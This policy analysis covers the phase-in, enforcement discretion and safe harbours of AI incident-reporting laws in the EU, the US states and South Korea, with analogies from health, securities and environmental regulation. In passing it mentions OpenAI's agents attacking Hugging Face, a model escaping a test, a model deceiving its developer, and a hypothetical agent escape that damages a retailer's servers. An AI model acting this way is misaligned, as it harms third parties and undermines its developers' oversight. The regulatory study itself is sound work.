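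### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU used the second method for general-purpose models. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the AI Act's amended timetable, the chapter on these models has applied since 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which lets the Commission fine their providers. Article 101 took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. So did the Commission's powers to investigate these providers, because they are in Chapter IX, which had no earlier starting date.

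For a year, therefore, a provider that failed to report a serious incident broke the law without risking an immediate fine. The Commission might still fine the provider later if it treats the failure to report as a breach that continued past August 2026. Separately, the AI Office promised to use its discretion to treat companies that sign the Code of Practice leniently.

The Hugging Face attack happened at the very end of that year. If OpenAI became aware of a reportable breach on 20 July 2026, the Code's five-day deadline expired on 25 July, eight days before fines became possible. The attack was already public when OpenAI notified EU authorities, so the notification is weak evidence that companies report without the threat of a fine. It does show that a duty without penalties can still give the authority information it can use.

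Under Article 111 of the Act, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This extra time matters less than it might in other industries, because the leading developers replace their models within months. It matters more for downloadable models, which companies may go on using for years after release.

### What the Omnibus leaves of Article 73

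The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duty as well as the penalties for high-risk systems. The rules for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring or law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

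The status of Article 73, the incident reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, is confusing because the Omnibus's new timetable doesn't mention it. The Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set the requirements for them. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

In practice, the duty to report serious incidents probably binds nobody yet. The classification rules in Section 1 are not in effect, so no system counts as high-risk for this purpose. The amended Article 111 supports this reading, because it applies the Act to high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates only if their designs change significantly on or after those dates. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also gives December 2027 and August 2028 as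 the starting dates for serious incident reporting.

| Rule | Reporting duty begins | Fines become possible |
|---|---|---|
| EU, newer general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| EU, such models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| EU, systems that are high-risk because of their use | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
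| EU, older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| California | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York and Illinois | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Article 111 also makes part of the information loss permanent. If a company sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it may never have to report an incident involving the tool, unless the tool is intended for public authorities. European Union legislators explained in a recital that one unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Many AI products change often enough to lose the exemption, but companies have a reason to argue that an update was not significant.

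The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If one company or corporate group builds both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system on top of it, the provider will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office must then pass the information to the authority in the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. Legislators also decided that Article 73 will not apply directly to AI in machinery, and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

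The EU AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but as far as the published record shows, the guidance is still unfinished. According to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft that month.

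In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, Caroli (2026) explains that the requirements were delayed because they would have taken effect before the relevant technical standards were final, which was widely considered unworkable for industry. This reason applies less to incident reporting. A company can't easily prove that its system is accurate or robust enough without an agreed standard, but it doesn't need one to report that the system has injured someone.

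A better argument for postponing Article 73 is that national authorities were not ready. The article gives an authority seven days to take appropriate measures after it receives a report, and European Union legislators cited the late establishment of those authorities as one reason for the delay. Companies also had trouble telling which systems were high-risk. The Commission did not publish even draft guidance on classification until May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Even so, legislators could have begun with a narrow duty to report deaths to the AI Office, which already receives reports about general-purpose models. Instead, they waited for the whole package, so the first mandatory reports about AI in hiring or policing will come 16 months later than planned.

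### South Korea, New York and Illinois

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period of at least a year on fines. During that time, the ministry intended to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. The law requires developers of the largest models to run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the ministry. Unlike California's law, it does not require them to report each incident within days.

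The Korean ministry's grace period weakens deterrence only slightly, because the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. A more serious weakness is that the words "at least" set a minimum length for the grace period but no end date. A company that doesn't know when fines will begin can put off the expense of preparing, and the ministry can extend the relief without returning to the legislature.

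New York's delay until January 2027 covers its whole law and gives the state time to set up the office that will receive the reports. Developers should still have reported many of the serious incidents from the year without New York reports to California, under its similar law, so the delay has lost less information than it otherwise would have. The exceptions would be incidents that a developer only suspected, which New York's law covers and California's may not.

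Illinois starts its reporting duty in January 2027, before it requires outside audits or makes developers follow a published safety framework. Without audits, officials are less likely to discover an incident that a company has not reported. But a company also takes less legal risk by reporting candidly in 2027, because its report can't prove a breach of a framework duty that has not yet begun, although the ban on misleading statements still applies. That makes 2027 a good year for Illinois developers to get used to reporting frankly, even if the legislature didn't intend the timetable to encourage it.

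### How phasing went in health, securities and ransomware

The US health department allowed a short penalty-free period in 2009. Congress had ordered hospitals, insurers and other health organisations to notify patients and the department when someone breached unprotected health records. The duty began on 23 September 2009, 30 days after the department published its rule. Congress had fixed that interval, so the department couldn't postpone the duty, but it announced that it would not impose sanctions for failing to give notice of breaches discovered before 22 February 2010. It still expected organisations to comply, and offered technical help.

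In the worked example, organisations would not report during such a period, but in practice they did. In its first report to Congress, the department counted 45 large breaches, those affecting at least 500 people, in the last 100 days of 2009 and 207 in 2010, or about 0.45 a day and then 0.57 a day. Forbearance also covered the first seven weeks of 2010. The increase is modest, and some of it may reflect growing familiarity with the rule.

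Health organisations had other reasons to report. The law also required them to tell the affected patients and, for the largest breaches, the local media, so an organisation that did so gained nothing by hiding the breach from the department. Many already had to notify patients under state law. The 2009 result therefore applies best to AI incidents that affect outsiders, such as Anthropic's visa applications, and poorly to incidents that only the developer can see.

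The department announced its first settlement over a late breach notification in January 2017, almost seven years after forbearance ended, when the hospital group Presence Health agreed to pay $475,000. A start date for penalties gives companies little reason to hurry if they learn that the authority rarely imposes them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, staggered the start of its 2023 cyber incident rule by company size. Most companies had to comply from 18 December 2023, and smaller ones from 15 June 2024. Companies have four business days to disclose material incidents on a public form, under Item 1.05. Under a limited safe harbour, missing the deadline does not by itself make a company liable under the main anti-fraud provisions, and the company keeps its right to use a simplified procedure for selling new securities. The SEC can still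 pursue the company for the missed filing, and the safe harbour does not protect false statements.

Companies soon began to use Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material. Some probably wanted to look forthcoming, or feared that the SEC would later disagree with their judgement. Investors could no longer tell from the heading whether a company considered an incident material. On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to put voluntary disclosures under Item 8.01 and keep Item 1.05 for material incidents.

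His statement came 25 days before the smaller companies had to start. The later start gave them time to prepare, as well as instructions prompted by the larger companies' mistakes, but it also meant the SEC lost about six months of mandatory disclosures from them. AI regulators can expect the same confusion, since companies will file mandatory reports under state law while federal agencies ask for voluntary ones about control incidents. Using separate forms for mandatory and voluntary reports from the first day would prevent much of it.

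Australia announced in advance that it would enforce its ransomware reporting rule in two phases. Since 30 May 2025, businesses with a turnover above A$3 million, and those responsible for critical infrastructure, have had 72 hours to report a ransomware payment. The Department of Home Affairs said it would focus on education until the end of 2025 and take action only over egregious failures. Active enforcement began on 1 January 2026. The maximum penalty is a little under A$20,000.

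The Australian design avoids two of the weaknesses described above. Companies knew when leniency would end, which Korean companies don't, and a company that deliberately hid a payment could not count on leniency even in the first phase. The duty is also narrow, and a business knows whether it has paid a ransom, so it seldom has to wonder whether an event is reportable. AI developers face much harder questions, so they might need a longer education phase. Comparing the number of payments reported before and after January 2026 would be the natural way to test whether enforcement increased reporting.

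### Do grace periods invite further delay?

Critics of phasing worry that one delay will lead to another. Companies that expect another postponement don't prepare, and their lack of preparation becomes an argument for postponing again. The EU's experience gives this view some support. Industry asked for relief, and legislators granted it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. Companies that had gambled on a delay still had the money that others had already spent on meeting the August deadline.

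The Commission had proposed that the starting date depend on when supporting measures were ready. European Union legislators replaced this with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. This was probably wise, because many of the companies that help to write technical standards are also subject to the rules, and a readiness condition would have rewarded them for working slowly. The legislators also wrote that the Commission should have support in place in time "to avoid further delays", but they can still amend the dates again.

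The US cyber incident reporting rule has gone through a longer series of delays. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law on 15 March 2022. It directs companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. But Congress left the details to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and no company has to report until CISA's final rule takes effect.

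CISA had until March 2024 to propose a rule and another 18 months after publication to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). It published the proposal in April 2024, so the final rule was due in October 2025. Before then, the government's regulatory agenda moved the expected date to May 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025) reported. CISA then planned public meetings for March and April 2026 to gather more views, but postponed them because its department's funding lapsed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) warned that the rule would probably be late again.

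The meetings took place in June, and the agency set a new target of September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). It missed that target too. On 1 October it sent the final rule to the White House budget office for review, the last major step before publication, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The review still appeared to be open in late November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect early in 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the law.

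CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. The government has received no mandatory reports from them under this law for the whole period, although it gets some of the same information by other routes. About 72,000 of them are defence contractors that already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

CIRCIA, however, never had a grace period. Its duty was delayed because it depended on an unfinished document, and the EU's high-risk rules were delayed for the same reason. The health department ended its forbearance on the announced day, the SEC kept both of its dates, and Australia moved to enforcement on schedule. In those three cases, the rule and its basic instructions existed before the relief began. This suggests that a short suspension of penalties under a finished rule is safer than a duty that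 waits for unfinished work, but five cases can't settle the matter, and the two delayed rules were also broader and more contested than the others.

When duties begin also depends on what happens if an institution misses its deadline. In the EU, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026 if legislators had done nothing, so they had to negotiate a new law under pressure, and Caroli records that they reached agreement at 4:30 in the morning. Under CIRCIA, companies have no duties until CISA acts, so each target it misses extends the delay.

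Drafters can make reporting duties begin before a rule is final. Congress told the US health department to issue an interim breach-reporting rule first and take comments afterwards, so the rule was in force about seven months after Congress asked for it. Organisations had been reporting for more than three years when the final version, which also replaced the interim rule's harm test, came out in January 2013. The department had the advantage of regulating an industry it already knew.

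Congress has also written fallback duties into law. A 1984 hazardous waste law provided that if the Environmental Protection Agency failed to set treatment standards on time, a ban on putting the untreated waste in the ground would take effect automatically. An AI statute could similarly require a minimum incident report from a fixed date, containing the few items that the state laws already require, and let the agency add its more detailed form when it is ready.

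## Setting and using an enforcement discretion policy

Once a grace period is over, an enforcer decides case by case which companies to pursue and how hard. An enforcement discretion policy is the enforcer's published explanation of how it will make those decisions. Without such an explanation, a company with an incident to report cannot predict them. An enforcer can often issue a policy within weeks, without new legislation, but it can usually withdraw the policy just as quickly.

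### What an enforcer can promise

The strongest promise is to take no action against companies that meet stated conditions. In March 2020, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it did not expect to seek penalties for missed routine monitoring and reporting if the pandemic had caused the lapse. Companies still had to report accidental releases of pollutants, because officials needed to hear about those at once. The EPA set no end date in the announcement. A group of states led by New York sued over the policy, and the EPA ended it on 31 August 2020.

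An enforcer can also promise a warning before any penalty. Article 99 of the EU AI Act lets member states include warnings among their enforcement measures. A warning suits a late or badly completed report, because the company can still put it right. It is less suitable for an underlying violation that has already hurt someone. Companies that expect a warning first may also wait for it before they spend money on compliance.

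A reduced penalty keeps some punishment in place and, if the enforcer publishes the discount, lets a company calculate what a report will cost. The US Treasury's sanctions office publishes its discount. For an egregious violation, its starting point is the maximum fine the law allows, or half that if the company disclosed the violation itself.

Finally, an enforcer can announce that it will concentrate on the worst cases, as South Korea and Australia did during their grace periods. This can backfire if the policy treats silent companies and reporting companies alike. In the earlier worked example, a company that stays silent has a one-in-five chance of discovery and expects to pay $300,000. If the enforcer's new priorities cut that chance to one in twenty, the company expects to pay only $75,000, which is less than the $100,000 in legal fees and lawsuits it would face after reporting, even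 if the enforcer waived the whole fine. The enforcer avoids this problem by counting deliberate concealment among the worst cases.

### The legal basis in the United States

US agencies have wide freedom to make these promises because courts rarely force them to enforce the law. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they have no power to review an agency's refusal to enforce. It thought agencies were better placed than judges to assess whether anyone broke the law, whether the agency would win, and whether the case is the best use of its staff. It added that an agency that declines to act is not using its coercive power over anyone's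 liberty or property.

Congress can override the presumption by giving an agency guidelines on when to enforce. The Court also left open whether judges could intervene if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it abdicated its statutory responsibilities. Conditionally forgiving late reports for a year falls well short of abdication. An agency that announced it would not enforce a reporting statute would come closer, though challengers would still need standing to sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states lacked standing to challenge federal priorities for immigration arrests.

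*Heckler* protects the agency much more than it protects a company that relies on the agency's promise. Agencies usually reserve the right to depart from a discretion policy, and a new administration can drop it. A company may have a defence if officials told it that its conduct was lawful and then prosecuted it. But a discretion policy still treats the conduct as illegal, so it seldom supports that defence.

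The policy also does not change the law that a court applies when someone other than the regulator sues. Under the Clean Water Act, private citizens can sue a polluter that the EPA has decided not to pursue. Likewise, a business attacked by an AI agent can still claim damages from a developer that a regulator has chosen not to penalise.

Other enforcers are also free to act, which matters in AI because the body that receives a report often cannot sue over it. In both New York and California, one office receives the reports and the Attorney General seeks the penalties. A promise of leniency from the receiving office would give little protection in either state unless the Attorney General joined it.

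### The White House position in October and November 2026

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, moved from threats to offers of relief within five weeks. In a statement on 9 October, prompted by Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications, it demanded incident reports but named no penalty or means of enforcement. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the task force described giving notice of harm and repairing it as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. RMF24 reports that the task force also expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement.

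The task force had good reason to leave out penalties, because presidential advisers cannot create a legal duty by issuing a statement. Any punishment would have to come from an existing law and an agency with power to enforce it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October. Two days later its head, Jay Clayton, was still talking about enforcement. MeriTalk reported him as saying that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website, but that he also wanted "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies and did not want to hold back their work.

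The Justice Department meanwhile set up a separate task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, through a memorandum dated 13 October and made public on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its jobs include recommending enforcement priorities and writing guidance on prosecutions and on how to evaluate a company's compliance measures. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they seek charges or settle an AI case. The task force would therefore be well placed to write a federal policy on companies that report their own incidents, but the memorandum contains no promise of leniency for them.

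At its meeting on 12 November, the White House task force changed its emphasis and urged agencies to be more lenient with companies over cybersecurity incidents, so that companies would not stay silent for fear of legal consequences. Published accounts disagree about which companies it meant.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian newspaper article that relays Bloomberg's reporting, says the recommendation is meant to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. Bloomberg's source, an administration official who asked not to be named because the meeting was closed, said that agencies' existing standards for acting on cyber incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. The official said agencies should therefore limit liability for the next 12 months, and perhaps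 for longer.

Other accounts describe leniency for companies that AI systems attack. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes a request that regulators not take enforcement action against companies when AI overwhelms their defences. It quotes the task force's statement, which refers to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, which also draws on the administration's statement, task force members discussed how to get providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks, energy companies and emergency services, to come forward about vulnerabilities and attacks. The task force's vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, separately described progress on reporting standards for AI developers.

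The second reading is more likely. Geller and Reuters both work from the official statement, while the first reading depends on a secondhand account of what an unnamed official said. The quoted words also fit the owner of a breached computer system better than the developer of the agent that breached it. The two groups can overlap, because AI companies are also targets. In the Hugging Face case, Hugging Face would qualify as a victim under either reading, while OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, would qualify only under the first.

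If the second reading is right, the recommendation has little to do with AI incident reporting laws. It would help a hospital hacked by an AI agent or a developer whose model weights were stolen, but not a developer deciding whether to disclose that its own model had escaped a test.

### What the November recommendation can change

Even a victim of an AI attack would get only partial protection. *Cyber Reporting Considerations* (Joe, 2025) describes several reporting duties that can apply to a single breach, each with its own deadline. Federal agencies, which could follow the recommendation, administer only some of these duties.

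| Reporting duty | Who can act on a violation | Effect of a federal agency's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies disclose a material incident within four business days | SEC; shareholders can sue over misleading statements | Leaves shareholders' claims alone |
| Health organisations notify a data breach within 60 days | Health department; state attorneys general | Leaves the states free to sue |
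| Defence contractors report within 72 hours | Defense Department; Justice Department; whistleblowers who sue on the government's behalf | Depends on the Justice Department, and whistleblowers can still file |
| New York financial firms report within 72 hours | State Department of Financial Services | None |

Under the defence contracting rule, a small reporting failure can become a large liability. Joe warns that a contractor that knowingly fails to report, or to install required security, risks a fraud case under the False Claims Act. A whistleblower can start such a case, and the government can ask a court to dismiss it only after the company has become a defendant.

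Agencies that adopt the recommendation will also have to decide whether a victim must report the attack to get relief. Suppose, in the worked example, that regulators waive the $500,000 fine for weak security for every victim but keep the $1 million fine for not reporting. Reporting then costs the company $100,000 and silence costs it $200,000 on average, so it reports. If regulators waive both fines, silence costs nothing and the company has no financial reason to report. Promising relief only because AI has made attacks harder to stop, without requiring a report, could therefore reduce reporting.

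As far as the public record shows, no agency had adopted a 12-month limit by 4 December. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and sits on the task force, attended the November meeting, but that does not commit the agency. The task force met AI companies again on 3 December and discussed the voluntary accord that six of them had signed. CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December to monitor model safety, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could make incidents easier to discover, which would strengthen the case for reporting them even without relief.

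Victims may lose protection in the meantime. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 legally protects businesses that carry out defensive monitoring and share threat information, and Reuters reported in November that it was due to expire in December. A recommendation to regulators cannot replace the Act, because only a statute can bar private lawsuits.

### The AI Office's first year

The European Commission's AI Office made a narrower promise than the White House task force and set an end date for it. In questions and answers on the Code of Practice, published in 2025, the Commission said how the AI Office would treat companies that signed the Code but did not immediately carry out every commitment. For one year from 2 August 2025, it would regard them as acting in good faith, would not treat them as having broken their commitments, and would work with them towards full compliance.

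The promise applied only to signatories of the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident reporting commitments. The promise also concerned unfinished implementation, so a developer still building its incident tracking system could rely on it, but one that had a working system and decided not to report an incident would have had a much weaker claim.

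The leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when fines became possible. The Commission had said from the start that it would fully enforce all providers' obligations from that date. Signing the Code still brings some advantages. Under its July 2025 guidelines for providers, the Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies have to demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

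A promise of this kind binds a regulator more firmly in the EU than in the United States. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a heating-pipe cartel case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will set fines. If it departs from them without good reason, it may breach the principles of equal treatment and legitimate expectations, and a company can challenge this in court. Questions and answers on a website are a weaker basis for such a challenge than formal guidelines on fines. They also commit only the Commission, so a national data protection authority could still investigate the same incident under its own law.

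### Credit for reporting in the AI Act's penalty rules

The AI Act treats self-reporting differently depending on the type of AI. For high-risk systems, Article 99(7) lists ten factors for national authorities to consider when deciding whether to fine a company and how much. One is how the authority learned of the infringement, in particular whether the company reported it. Others are the company's cooperation and any steps it took to reduce harm to those affected.

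Article 101, which governs fines for general-purpose models, has no such factor. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also take account of commitments the company made under a code of practice. Prompt reporting is one of those commitments, so a signatory could argue that a timely report should lower its fine for the underlying violation. A company that hasn't signed the code would have to rely on proportionality alone. The Commission could remove the doubt by publishing how much a report would reduce a fine.

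It is also unclear whether a legally required report earns any credit under Article 99. The EU's data protection law contains a nearly identical factor for setting fines. In guidelines adopted in 2017, European data protection authorities said that a company cannot claim mitigation merely for notifying a breach as required. If AI authorities take the same view, the provider of a faulty hiring tool would get no credit for filing the incident report on time, but it might get some for volunteering information the authority had not asked for, such as the fact that test records were missing.

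The US Justice Department's Criminal Division has a similar rule in its corporate enforcement policy, as revised in May 2025. A disclosure counts as voluntary only if the company had no existing obligation to make it to the department. On that wording, a developer that state law requires to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services could still disclose it voluntarily to the department, unless a future federal law required the developer to report it there too.

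### The EPA Audit Policy

The EPA has the longest-running policy of this kind with serious research behind it. It introduced the Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. A company that finds and discloses its own environmental violation can have much of the penalty removed if it meets nine conditions:

- it found the violation systematically, through an environmental audit or a compliance management system;
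- it found it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement required;
- it disclosed the violation in writing within 21 days of discovery;
- it did so before a regulator, whistleblower or private plaintiff was on to the violation;
- it corrected the violation and repaired any harm, normally within 60 days;
- it took steps to prevent the violation from happening again;
- it had no recent record of the same or closely related violations;
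- the violation caused no serious actual harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an existing order or agreement;
- it cooperated with the EPA.

The 21 days begin when anyone working for the company has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. An engineer's knowledge is enough, so the company cannot delay the start by keeping the news from its lawyers.

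The EPA divides a penalty into two parts. One recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other reflects the gravity of the violation. A company that meets all nine conditions pays nothing for gravity. If it meets every condition except systematic discovery, the EPA cuts the gravity part by 75%. In both cases the EPA can still recover the savings, although it may waive that part if the amount is insignificant. The EPA also generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the conditions, even if the discovery was not systematic, but the Justice Department makes the final decision on charges.

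Suppose that $120,000 of the $500,000 fine in the worked example recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other $380,000 reflects the gravity of the violation. With the full reduction in the gravity portion, the company pays a $120,000 fine, and reporting costs it $220,000 in total. Staying silent costs $300,000 on average, so the company reports. With the 75% reduction, the fine is $215,000 and reporting costs $315,000, slightly more than staying silent. A company unsure whether its discovery counts as systematic might therefore not report. Recovering the savings preserves deterrence, because a company cannot profit by breaking a rule and then confessing.

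The biggest obstacle to copying the EPA's policy for AI is that it excludes violations found through required monitoring. If the law requires a factory to measure its emissions continuously and the instrument records a breach, the factory gets no penalty reduction for disclosing it. The EPA wants to reward companies for checks the law does not require. But providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must track and report serious incidents, so a similar exclusion would cover much of what they find.

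The exclusion for serious harm would remove most of what is left, because nearly all the incidents reportable under the American state laws involve such harm. The one exception is a model's deception of its developer, which is reportable only if it materially increases catastrophic risk, and an enforcer might call that an imminent danger. The condition about outside discovery would also have disqualified OpenAI, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack first.

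An AI regulator that wants to encourage mandatory reports would need to rewrite these conditions. It could keep the full penalty for serious harm but reduce the penalty for violations that contributed to it, such as a missing access control, if the company disclosed them early. It could also apply the EPA's terms almost unchanged to near misses and control incidents that the state laws don't cover, where reporting is still voluntary.

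### Evidence from the Audit Policy

In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy with those that the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-disclosed violation was relatively minor, and disclosures were more likely to concern reporting and record-keeping failures. The EPA had cited the number of disclosures as a sign of success, but these findings cast doubt on that.

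One possible explanation for the finding is that companies concealed their serious violations because the discount was too small or because they feared lawsuits and criminal charges. Another is that companies that audit themselves have few serious violations left to disclose. The EPA's rules also affected the results, because they excluded cases of serious harm and many of the violations that mandatory emissions monitoring would reveal. The comparison cannot show how many serious violations companies found and concealed.

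Later research is more favourable. Short and Toffel, in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been the target of enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency and enforcement thus seem to work together, as the economic model of self-reporting predicts. An AI regulator that offered leniency while cutting back its inspections might get few disclosures.

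Toffel and Short then found, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), that regulators moved enforcement resources away from companies that had disclosed violations and committed to self-policing. These companies went on to improve both their legal compliance and their environmental performance, which suggests that the EPA was right to trust them. However, the programme may not have caused all of the improvement, because a company that decides to disclose may already have resolved to improve, perhaps under new management. Statistical methods can only partly separate that decision from the programme's effect.

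The studies do not contradict each other, because a policy can attract mainly minor disclosures and still identify companies that deserve fewer inspections. Identifying such companies is less useful for AI, where there are too few large developers for a regulator to save much by inspecting some of them less. An AI regulator needs to hear about serious incidents, and the EPA's record is least reassuring about whether companies would disclose those.

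### A checklist for a usable policy

Before relying on a policy, a company's lawyers will want to know whether it covers their case, for how long, and who could sue anyway. A usable policy settles five points:

- Scope. The policy should name the reporting duties, types of incident and penalties that it covers. It should state whether relief extends to a late report, to the underlying violation, or to both, and whether it is for the developer of an AI system, for the victim of an attack, or for each of them. The accounts of the November recommendation differ on this last point.
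- Conditions. A company should be able to tell, on the day it decides whether to report, if it qualifies. Filing by a set date, correcting the fault and preserving the logs are easy to check. "Reasonable protections" are not, unless the policy explains them. The policy should also state that a legally required report can qualify, and that deliberate concealment cannot.
- Duration. A start and end date are not enough. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, so one that merely holds off for 12 months could sue in the second year over an incident from the first. The policy should tie relief to the date of the incident or the report, and promise that companies that have already reported will keep their relief if the agency withdraws the policy.
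- Issuer. The promise should come from the body that can bring the case. For the reporting laws in New York and California, this is the Attorney General. A task force can recommend a policy, but each federal agency has to adopt it for the laws it enforces.
- Whom it binds. The policy should list the enforcers that have agreed to follow it and warn that courts, private plaintiffs and everyone else remain free to act. If the agency can refer a case to criminal prosecutors, it should say when it will do so. A joint policy signed by the regulator, the Justice Department and the relevant state attorneys general would be harder to negotiate, but a company could rely on it far more safely than on a promise from one of them.

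## Drafting a safe harbour for the report

A discretion policy binds only the enforcers that adopt it. Keeping a report out of court requires a statute, because judges decide what counts as evidence and regulators don't control private plaintiffs. American companies especially need one, since the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination does not cover corporations. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, that the Commission cannot compel a company to give answers that admit an infringement. That protection is untested for companies reporting under the AI Act.

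The drafter must decide which reports the law protects, which consequences it bars, what a company must do to qualify, what exceptions apply, and who bears the burden of proof. The choice of consequences matters most, because it determines whether the law protects the report or the conduct the report describes.

### Protecting the report or the conduct

Under use protection, a company can still lose a case on evidence other than its report, whereas immunity for the conduct removes the liability however strong that evidence is.

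Suppose an engineer switches off an access control to speed up a test, in breach of the developer's published safety framework. An AI agent escapes as a result and does $5 million of damage to a retailer's servers. The developer reports the incident on time and admits what the engineer did. A regulator could fine the developer $500,000 for the breach. The retailer would have a 30% chance of winning a lawsuit with only its own server logs as evidence, and a 90% chance if it could also use the report.

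| Protection | Regulator's fine | Retailer's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | The report proves the breach | 90% chance if the retailer obtains the report |
| No-admission clause | The report is still evidence, but the company can dispute what it proves | Slightly below 90% |
| Confidentiality | The regulator can still use the report | Depends on whether a court orders the company to hand it over |
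| Use protection | The regulator needs other evidence, such as a whistleblower's | 30%, or more if the company's original records help |
| Penalty waiver | None | 90% |
| Immunity for the conduct | None, even if a whistleblower proves the breach | None |

Without protection, reporting raises the developer's expected damages from $1.5 million to $4.5 million, and waiving the whole $500,000 fine would not offset the increase. Use protection removes the extra $3 million, leaving the $1.5 million the developer would have faced if it had stayed silent. Immunity removes that $1.5 million too, so the retailer bears the loss and the developer profits from reporting. To encourage a report, the law only has to remove the costs that reporting adds.

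A drafter must also decide how far use protection extends. If the regulator reads the report and then demands the engineer's messages, a narrow clause lets it use the messages. A broader clause also bars the regulator from using evidence that the report led it to, which lawyers call derivative use.

Broad protection for a report can undermine a later case against whoever made it. In 1987, Congress compelled Oliver North, a White House aide, to testify about the Iran-Contra affair. His immunity covered both his testimony and any evidence derived from it. An appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because prosecutors had not shown that their witnesses were unaffected by his testimony. Under similar protection, an AI regulator whose staff both read reports and investigate companies would have the same difficulty showing that its evidence was independent of the reports.

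A clause that only bars using the report itself as evidence does little to protect a company from the regulator, which can read the report and then ask for the records it mentions. The clause works better against private plaintiffs, who never see the report. A drafter could therefore combine this narrow protection with a fixed reduction in the regulator's penalty, which would avoid arguments about where each piece of evidence came from.

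### Which reports to protect

Protection is easiest to justify for voluntary reports, since without it the authority may receive no reports. In the US, NASA runs a reporting system for pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot use these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. If a person reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation, but it waives any fine or licence suspension.

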